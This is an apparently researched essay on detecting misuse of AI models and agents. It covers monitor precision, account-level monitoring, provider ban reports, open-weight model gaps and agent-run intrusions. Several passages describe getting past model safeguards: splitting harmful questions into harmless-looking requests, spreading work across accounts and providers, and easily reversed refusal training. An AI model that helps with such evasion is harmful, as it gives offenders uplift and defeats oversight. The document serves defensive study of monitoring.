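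By this measure, the monitors that judged the agent's actions succeeded on only 33% to 50% of the harmful tasks that had been split into smaller requests. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm itself. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, so these monitors may protect people better than the score suggests. But someone who investigates an early alarm will find less evidence and may dismiss it.

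Most of the models used as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations even when the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity.

A finished trace may have hundreds of entries. A model can summarise each part and then write a report on the whole, so that a reviewer doesn't have to read every entry. Tian and colleagues found that this method improved their monitors' performance by up to 13%. The report comes too late to stop an email that the workflow has already sent, but it can show the company whom to warn and whether to look at the same user's other sessions.

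### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real misuse, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose that 100 of a million runs are malicious, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. If a company banned every flagged user, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

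Now suppose that a second, independent review keeps 95% of the true alerts and clears 99% of the false ones.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Malicious runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| After the second review | 85.5 | 100 | 46% | 14.5 |

The second review raises precision about fiftyfold, but it also raises the number of missed cases from 10 to between 14 and 15. A person spending five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to do the review.

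Benchmarks can hide this problem because about half of their examples are harmful. A monitor that catches 96% of misuse and flags 10% of harmless runs would have a precision of about 91% on an evenly divided test set. In the million runs above, its precision would be about 0.1%.

The calculation for the second review depends heavily on that review being independent of the first, which is doubtful. Some legitimate work, such as an authorised test of whether hospital staff recognise deceptive emails, closely resembles misuse, and what misled the first monitor would probably mislead the second. If 5% of the false alerts were impossible to clear from the same evidence, about 595 false alerts would remain instead of 100, and precision would fall from 46% to about 13%.

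The two stages of Anthropic's action classifier, for example, are not independent reviews. The same model performs both using the same material, and only the final instruction differs. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct ones. If the complete system performed equally well on the million runs, it would catch 83 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 4,000 false alerts, so about 2% of its alerts would be correct. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured single actions by overeager agents, not whole runs by malicious users.

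The precision a company needs depends on what it does with an alert. Blocking one action and letting the agent try something else disrupts an honest user very little, so a monitor can do that on weak evidence. Suspending an account or calling the police requires much stronger evidence. A second reviewer is more likely to find that evidence by consulting a different source, such as by asking the hospital whether it ordered a security exercise.

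## Monitoring an account across many sessions

A reviewer could check an alert against independent evidence by looking at the same user's other sessions. Account-level monitoring combines evidence from many sessions of one user, so it can reveal a purpose that no single session makes clear. It also requires the company that runs the model to keep and examine records of its customers' work, most of which is lawful.

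### Why one session may not be enough

A monitor that reads a workflow's whole plan can detect that replies to a friendly email lead to someone else's login page. If the work is spread over several sessions, the monitor can no longer read the whole plan at once. For example, the session that collects a hospital's staff names looks like a recruiter's, and the session that writes the emails looks like a training department's.

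Some misuse consists of thousands of conversations that each look ordinary. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an app studio in China that used Claude to pose as members of more than 20 dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 real people. Claude's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. The operator's traffic as a whole was much more suspicious, because one business was running thousands of personas.

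### A benchmark for covert misuse

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University built a test for this kind of misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025, revised April 2026) assumes that an offender has two models, a weak one that will answer anything but lacks the necessary knowledge and a strong one that has the knowledge but refuses harmful requests. The offender uses the strong model for parts of the task that look harmless and the weak one to combine the answers.

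They define misuse uplift as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share that the offender completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. This is a difference, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio, and its baseline is a weak AI model instead of a person with a search engine. Brown and colleagues suggest that such a model can serve as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a novice.

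To measure this, the researchers needed questions that a weak model cannot answer and a strong model refuses to answer. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful, producing 4,800 candidates. Three filters then cut the biology questions to 50.

| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three capable models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
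| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The researchers also kept some cybersecurity questions, for which agreement among three models replaces an expert's answer key. The test could therefore reward an error that all three models share.

GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the researchers' software split each question into smaller requests, the combined answers were right 50.6% of the time. This increase of 49 percentage points is larger than the misuse uplift, because the weak model would get some answers right by guessing. If it guessed correctly a quarter of the time, the uplift would be about 26 points. Today's open-weight models are much stronger than the weak models in this experiment, so the uplift over them would probably be smaller.

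### The thirty most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect the divided questions. They labelled requests derived from the refused questions as harmful. For comparison, they used requests made the same way from the original test, which models almost never refuse. Both sets covered similar subjects, so a monitor could not succeed just by flagging all biology.

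Llama Guard 3, a small model made to classify requests, did only slightly better than chance on single requests. The researchers improved it by training it on a fifth of the examples, then used it as the first part of an account-level monitor.

The tuned classifier gives each of a user's requests a suspicion score. The monitor keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests, or all of them if the user has made fewer than 30. When a new request arrives, a model reads the stored ones together, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user appears to be pursuing something harmful. If so, the monitor blocks the user's later requests.

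Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones helps when a project lasts for weeks, since an important early request stays on the list. The monitor also stores little text and needs only one extra model call for each new request.

The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged. AUC is also the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half:

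$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

Suppose two harmful users score 0.9 and 0.5, and three harmless users score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a harmful user with a harmless one, and the harmful user scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would have an AUC of 1.

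| Model that makes the judgement | AUC, without the stored requests | AUC, with the stored requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned for this task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Without the longer history, the larger model did worse than the tuned classifier. It gained much more from the history, probably because it was better at working out how the requests fitted together.

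An AUC of 0.86 would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because a provider can tolerate very few false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor set to flag 1% of harmless users would catch about 6% of harmful ones at an AUC of 0.71 and 21% at 0.86. That would be a large improvement, but the monitor would still miss most harmful users, and most of its alerts would be false because misuse is rare.

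A determined user can still degrade the monitor's performance.

### Newer monitors

Both classifiers date from 2024, and more capable models would probably do better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested newer models and also found that more context helped, although the context came from earlier in the same conversation, not from a user's other sessions.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which shares some authors with the covert-misuse benchmark, describes a system that monitors across accounts. The system groups similar hacking-related requests, whoever sent them. Once a request or its group has accumulated enough suspicious evidence, a second model reads the group's most suspicious transcripts and a summary of the rest. This model is instructed to treat a pattern that recurs in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition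 within one.

This could help a provider recognise an operation that uses many accounts. However, 30 students doing the same security exercise would also send similar requests in many sessions, so the second model would have to distinguish a class from a criminal group.

### From an alert to a ban

Providers combine automatic tools with human investigators. Some of the tools look for patterns of use without starting from a suspect. Clio, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, groups millions of conversation snippets so that analysts can look for coordinated abuse by reading descriptions of the groups instead of every conversation. Brown and colleagues note that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well it detects abuse. The approach also gives only partial privacy, because a provider that wants to ban someone has to trace the group back to particular accounts.

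Other investigations start with a single alert. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but investigators looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians while placing the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

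An investigation can also begin outside the provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the institute, and judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

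Google describes a similar mix of measures for its Gemini models. It uses classifiers and protections built into the model, and disables malicious accounts. It also uses what it learns from these cases to improve the safeguards, according to SecurityBrief, a trade news site.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it compares accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for each of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber-related misuse. An account gets up to 35 points for the threat its user poses, including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. The score covers the account's activity in Anthropic's chatbot, coding agent and developer service, so misuse of the coding agent would count even if the account's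 chats showed none.

The 2025 espionage group had a risk score of 100, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk. The group differed from those accounts because it had built software to make Claude link the techniques into an attack. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have underestimated the group. Anthropic is developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions, which would also be relevant to generated workflows.

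The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned.

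### What outsiders can verify

Provider reports are the main public source on misuse of commercial models, but outsiders can check only parts of them.

| Report | What outsiders can check | What depends on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the dating apps | The names of several apps and the web addresses they used | How many people talked to the invented members, and that Claude wrote the messages |
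| Anthropic on biological research | Very little | What the researchers did, and how much Claude helped |
| Anthropic on 832 banned accounts | The design of the risk score | Whether the bans and individual scores were justified |
| OpenAI on the Burke Institute | The website and its claims about its members | That people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote it |

Researchers outside OpenAI say the Burke Institute falsely listed them as affiliated, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their statements support the claim that the institute was deceptive, but they don't show who ran the ChatGPT accounts.

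The table also leaves out an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia. The attackers used hotel internet services to reach their targets, a method Microsoft had described in its own account in July 2026. Microsoft's account makes Anthropic's more convincing because it draws on different evidence, but it does not verify what the attackers asked Claude to do.

Anthropic has a good reason for saying little about the biology cases. It withheld the names of institutions and countries because exposure could harm the people involved, who are working scientists, and it does not claim that they intended harm. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the company was right to ban them.

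Publishing names has risks too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian influence campaign that ran a research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the organisation recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published appeared to be their own original research. An investigator who treated everyone connected with the campaign as a conspirator would have accused innocent people.

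### When an account is not a person

Account-level monitoring works best when each person has one account and nobody else uses it. Anthropic found an account that a reseller had shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that kept the 30 most suspicious requests from this account would combine several people's work. It could find a malicious pattern that none of them intended, or miss one customer's project among the rest.

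The account may also belong to a victim. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a case described by Google and reported by SecurityBrief, an intruder broke into a victim's cloud environment and switched on AI services there. The suspicious activity was real in both cases, but an automatic ban would have locked out the legitimate customer. A human investigator could notice a sudden change in the account's behaviour and contact its owner.

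One person can also have several accounts, as the returning operator of the biology platform did. Brown and colleagues argue that account-level monitoring is still useful, since opening new accounts takes effort and may attract attention. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that such monitoring depends on reliably linking a user's accounts, and note that stronger links reduce access and privacy.

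Identity checks are one way to make those links. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity and ban those who fail. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could go further and adopt checks like those banks run on new customers.

Checking the identity of only suspicious account holders spares most people, but it does little to stop someone whose new account has not yet attracted attention. Checking everyone would deter more offenders, but the provider would then hold every user's real name alongside their conversations. That would seriously deter journalists and dissidents with good reason to fear the government, and it would shut out some people who have no identity documents.

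People can also divide their work among providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures, so no provider had a complete record. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, told the other AI companies what it had found, and gave Apple and Google details that could help them identify the apps.

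Sharing of this kind gives investigators a wider view than any one company has, but it can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly reports a security researcher and three others act on the report, the researcher loses access to four services. A provider that receives a report should therefore look for evidence in its own records before banning anyone. The report doesn't need to include complete conversations, because a web address or a description of the method may be enough to start an investigation.

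### The cost to lawful users

The privacy objection is that a provider has to search the work of many lawful users to find a few offenders. People tell AI models about their health, their employers' plans and their unpublished research. A store of the 30 most suspicious requests from each account is smaller than a complete history, but it is likely to contain some of the most sensitive requests. For example, it would include a novelist's questions about poison without the context that they were for a novel.

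In one such search, described in its own report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company argues that researchers who use its models inadvertently disclose secrets that are valuable for defence, and that this could support policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. That may be true, and governments might have no other warning of a dangerous programme. But using the record this way turns it from a means of enforcing the terms of service into a source of intelligence about the company's users.

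Monitoring can expose the data of people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that several Chinese AI companies had secretly sent their own customers' conversations to Claude. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Many of those people would not have known that Anthropic could read what they wrote, so they could not have agreed to it.

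Security researchers' ordinary work resembles an attack, so a monitor that counted alarms would flag the most active researchers first. In a hypothetical example, a monitor treats 1% of an ordinary programmer's requests as highly suspicious and 20% of a security researcher's. The programmer would reach 30 suspicious requests after about 3,000 requests, and the researcher after only about 150. A model that reads the requests together could use a longer history to clear users as well as incriminate them, for example if the requests show that the researcher always works on the same employer's systems.

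Some of these drawbacks are easier to justify when misuse could kill many people and when a provider has no less intrusive way to detect it. They are harder to justify for minor violations, so a company could reasonably keep records to look for evidence of a planned biological attack but not to find someone who writes spam.

### Appeals, deletion and vetted access

An appeal lets a wrongly banned user supply evidence that the provider lacks, such as a contract for a security test. The provider has to explain its suspicion in enough detail for an honest user to answer it, but a detailed explanation could also teach offenders what the monitor detects. As a compromise, the provider could name the conduct without revealing how the monitor found it, and have someone who did not make the original decision review the reply. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 832 bans in their study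 Anthropic later reversed, so the study gives no estimate of how often bans are mistaken.

An appeal can restore access only after the suspension has already done harm. A researcher who loses access on the day a serious flaw becomes public, for example, may need it back within hours. Suspending only the suspicious activity and leaving the rest of the account open would do less harm while the account is under review.

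Deleting records quickly limits what employees, thieves or governments can later obtain, but a provider that deletes everything after 30 days cannot compare a request with one from two months earlier. The provider could instead delete ordinary conversations soon and keep flagged ones until an investigation ends. This would leave less data in storage than keeping everything, but users flagged by mistake would still have less privacy than everyone else.

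Some customers arrange for a provider to keep none of their data. Anthropic reports that the biology platform used such a service to hide its content, and argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires at least some data retention. The platform is a good example of the problem, but it doesn't establish how long providers must keep records, or that they must keep them for every customer.

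Under vetted access, people instead show in advance that their work is legitimate. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders use its models for tasks that attackers also perform and that the company's safeguards would otherwise restrict. The company's division between Fable and Mythos applies the same idea to a whole model.

There is some evidence that restricting stronger models can limit harm. One researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, all the exchanges took place on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had mainly provided clerical help. Restrictions can also send people elsewhere. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities, then turned to an older Claude model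 and a competitor's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

With vetting, some errors happen at the application stage instead, when a provider can ask questions before anyone loses access. Vetting favours people with a recognised employer, so independent researchers and students may wait longer or fail to qualify. An employer's name is also limited evidence of safe intentions. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, so a provider would have had to assess the project as well as the person's credentials.

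## Detecting misuse that model providers cannot see

A model provider can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because that person doesn't need an account with the provider. Other companies whose services the workflow uses may still notice the misuse, and so may the organisation it targets.

### Where a provider's records end

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of the safeguards that providers normally use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the parameters can often reverse that training easily. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, because copies remain on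 other people's computers.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards from the start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this through Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so an independent test would be more convincing.

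The largest open models don't fit on a personal computer. Moonshot AI's download page for one of them, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, explains how to run it on a private server, but the compressed files take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to a Chinese news report on the release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Most individuals would have to rent machines to run it, so a cloud company would at least know who was paying. Someone running a smaller model at home would leave no such record. With the same compression, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Koh and colleagues used to run a whole team of agents would take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer.

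Providers may also be unable to see workflow software. Unit 42, the research division of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents, in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). If someone connects such software to a commercial model, the provider receives what the software sends to the model, but may never see the complete plan or learn what the ordinary programs in the workflow did.

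With resold access, the provider can read the requests but doesn't know who made them. The reseller knows its customers, or at least how they paid, and has little reason to report them. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a company's AI services can hide their traffic among the company's own and leave the company with the bill.

Hackers also divide their work among providers, as the dating-app studio did. In a campaign that Unit 42 investigated and IT Brew reported, the attacker ran an agent on DeepSeek's model and used Claude Code to test network connections. There were also signs of the coding agents Codex and Qwen Code. Anthropic's records of the campaign may therefore have contained little more than network tests, which many programmers run every day.

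### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models matter less to defenders if they are much weaker than the models that providers monitor. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the difference in days:

$$L(t) = t - \min\{u : C(u) \ge O(t)\}$$

$O(t)$ is the best score of any open-weight model on day $t$, and $C(u)$ is the best score of any publicly available closed model on day $u$. The formula counts the days since a closed model first reached today's best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

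Open-weight models are further behind in hacking ability, by six to seven months according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The research group Epoch AI combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April.

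| Source and ability measured | Date | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general, US models only | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |

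AISI found that the gap had narrowed after staying at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that it has widened again, because the two groups used different tests and Epoch AI warns that some of its scores rest on only a few tests. The choice of test affects the result. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

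Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI's attempts to take over a simulated company network cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real company's network would be harder to take over.

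### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In April, Anthropic gave a group of trusted defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software without human help. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, according to Fasano and colleagues, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind.

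Finding a weakness protects people only after they install the fix. As an invented example, suppose that every 60 days, half the computers that still lack a fix receive it. After 93 days, 34% would still be vulnerable, and after 200 days, 10% would be. A gap of six or seven months would therefore leave less than a third as many computers exposed as a gap of three months.

A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the weakness was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human input, in an environment cut off from the internet. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Developers therefore have to get fixes to users quickly, before attackers can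 use what the fixes reveal.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people have exaggerated the danger of open models. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and pointed out that the Firefox attack would still require getting victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert largely kept to this view after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but admitted to being nervous about it. The NCSC's November report of a marked rise in attacks by agentic frameworks gives some reason for that nervousness, although attackers could already get cheap open models before GLM-5.3.

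Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week.

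### Who else could notice

A generated workflow that acts on the outside world usually needs third-party services, and the companies that run those services each have some evidence of what the workflow does.

| Who might notice | What they can observe | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow platform | The steps, the links between them and each run | Disable the workflow |
| Cloud company | Who rents the machines and how much they use them | End the rental |
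| Provider of a tool, such as email | Requests to its own service | Limit or close the account |
| Payment service | Amounts, recipients and timing | Delay or refuse a transfer |
| Targeted organisation | Logins, commands and messages on its own systems | Block access and isolate machines |

The plan is most visible on the workflow platform. In the hospital scheme, the platform could find the link that carries the staff's passwords to a login page. A company that hosts workflows, such as n8n, can check for such links and disable the workflow, unless the offender runs the software on a private server.

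Chan and colleagues point out that a company operating an agent can generally read everything the agent produces, while a tool provider receives only what concerns its own service. An email company, for example, would have the deceptive messages but not the later logins. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could help oversee large groups of agents that nobody offers as a service. This would help most with operations that need many machines, because a small operation would look like any other cloud rental.

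Payment services intervene late in an attack, but they can do so without knowing whether an AI system was involved. A bank can hold an unusually large transfer to a new recipient until someone confirms it. Fraud is harder to catch when attackers have altered the underlying business records, as they did in the Indian cases, because a fraudulent payment may then match an apparently genuine invoice.

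### What agent-run break-ins leave behind

The targeted organisation may have the best evidence, because the attack has to reach its systems whichever model or platform the attacker used. The Unit 42 study *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins. The agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces of how they worked.

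*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes the study, in which Unit 42 followed more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 against targets in government, logistics, manufacturing, education and other sectors. In every case, attackers got in through a vulnerable web application and installed a small program that let them control the server remotely. They then handed the attack over to an agent.

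In one campaign, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. It explored the server and then mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a person was in control. The agent seems to have been faster, although a median and an average are not directly comparable.

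Defenders would need to measure speed while the attacker is active, because an average over the whole campaign can make an agent look slower than a person. Another campaign exceeded 8,000 commands over 12 days, which averages about one every two minutes.

Speed alone would also produce many false alarms, because backup programs and other scripts run commands even faster. But an ordinary script does not usually invent a new approach when a command fails, and a person normally needs more than a few seconds to do so. Rapid commands that also respond sensibly to errors, as in the June ransomware attack, are therefore better evidence of an agent than either sign alone.

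The agents also left section headings and notes about their reasoning in the scripts they wrote. These can help investigators work out what happened, but they are a habit of current models that future models may not share. Headings and notes may also be more common in the study than in real attacks, because investigators are more likely to recognise an agent that leaves them and might attribute the work of one that doesn't to a person.

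An organisation can create its own evidence by planting a decoy, such as a password that no employee has any reason to use. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder, so an alert is unlikely to be false. Decoys are particularly well suited to detecting agentic frameworks, because the exhaustive searching that the NCSC described is likely to find them.

### Responding before the attack is over

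An agent working at the pace of the 140-minute campaign would run about 170 more commands while an analyst spent half an hour reviewing an alert. Unit 42 therefore recommends automatic responses that cancel passwords, end open sessions and isolate cloud accounts simultaneously. Taking these steps one by one could give an agent time to switch to an account that still worked. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, investigated an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. Google has also published advice on responding to such intrusions.

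Such a response can itself do damage. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post by Dave Chismon, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker needs to know whether a method will work, but a defender who wants to shut down a hospital's records system must also persuade the people who depend on it, and someone has to take responsibility if the alarm was false.

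Attackers can also tolerate far more mistakes than defenders can. In the campaign that IT Brew reported, the attacker tried more than 460 targets and Unit 42 could confirm only three break-ins, a confirmed success rate of less than 1%. The campaign may still have been worthwhile for the attacker. A hospital could not keep using a defensive agent if less than 1% of its decisions to disconnect a machine were correct.

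Chismon nevertheless thinks defenders can do a lot with agents. Organisations could reduce the political problem by agreeing beforehand which actions an agent may take without asking. A hospital could let an agent cancel a suspicious login at once, since the employee can log in again, but require it to ask a named manager before shutting down a system that doctors are using.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

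Chan and colleagues proposed three ways for people other than the model's developer to learn what agents are doing. An *agent identifier* indicates to a website or other service that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. *Real-time monitoring* analyses the agent's activity as it happens. An *activity log* records that activity so that investigators can reconstruct events that took a long time or involved several agents. The paper compares the benefits and drawbacks of these measures and does not call for introducing them immediately.

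In the hospital scheme, an identifier on each email could let the email company connect messages the same agent sent from different addresses. If the company reported them, the agent's operator could check its log to find who had given the agent the task. The operator would keep the log, the email company would keep the messages, and an investigator would combine them when there was good reason. Keeping all the records in one place would make investigations easier, but it would also give whoever controlled them a detailed record of other people's work. Chan and colleagues treat privacy and the concentration of power as serious concerns.

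Companies have adopted these measures unevenly. The large model providers monitor their own services and keep at least some records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Identifiers are harder to introduce because the companies that run agents must cooperate with the services the agents visit.

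A malicious operator would not attach an identifier or keep a log. Identifiers could still help if nearly all honest agents carried them, because a missing one would then be suspicious. Suppose one in 10,000 agent visits is malicious, and malicious agents never carry identifiers. If half of the honest agents carry them, a visit without one has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. If 99% do, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. That would justify checking the visitor more closely or limiting what it may do, but not an accusation.

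This calculation assumes the service knows its visitor is an agent. An agent using an ordinary web browser may pass for a person, and requiring everyone to prove they are human would burden many people just to hinder the few who run such agents. Identifiers are therefore more useful for tracing agents whose operators follow the rules, including agents that someone has misused or hijacked.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

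The AI Act gives relatively little attention to deliberate misuse of agents, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. But a voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, calls for extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect models from theft.

The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests and limiting access to vetted users. Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism of filters and refusals applies here too, since neither works well against a long series of ordinary actions. The Code also mentions tools for monitoring incidents among agents, and ways of identifying models, much as Chan and colleagues had proposed, but does not require them.

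Responsibility is also divided. In the hospital scheme, one company might have trained the model, another written the workflow software and a third rented out the server. The Act assigns each company duties based on its role, and relies heavily on developers to disclose information to the others. Gardhouse and colleagues call this division of responsibility the "many hands" problem and argue that disclosure does not solve it. The company that understands the model best may know nothing about the workflow, and there may be no company that knows enough to recognise the harm.

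Regulators face a similar difficulty because they check companies only occasionally. An annual review could establish whether a company monitors its agents, but it would not help stop an attack that takes 140 minutes. Developers of open-weight models also cannot apply the Code's filters and access limits to people who run their own copies.

### Measures that work without detection

Fixing a weakness protects an organisation from everyone who would have exploited it, including attackers no model provider could detect. All the campaigns in Dekel and Fakterman's study began with a vulnerable web application, so securing those applications would have blocked the agents' way in. The NCSC similarly judged in November that basic security would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen.

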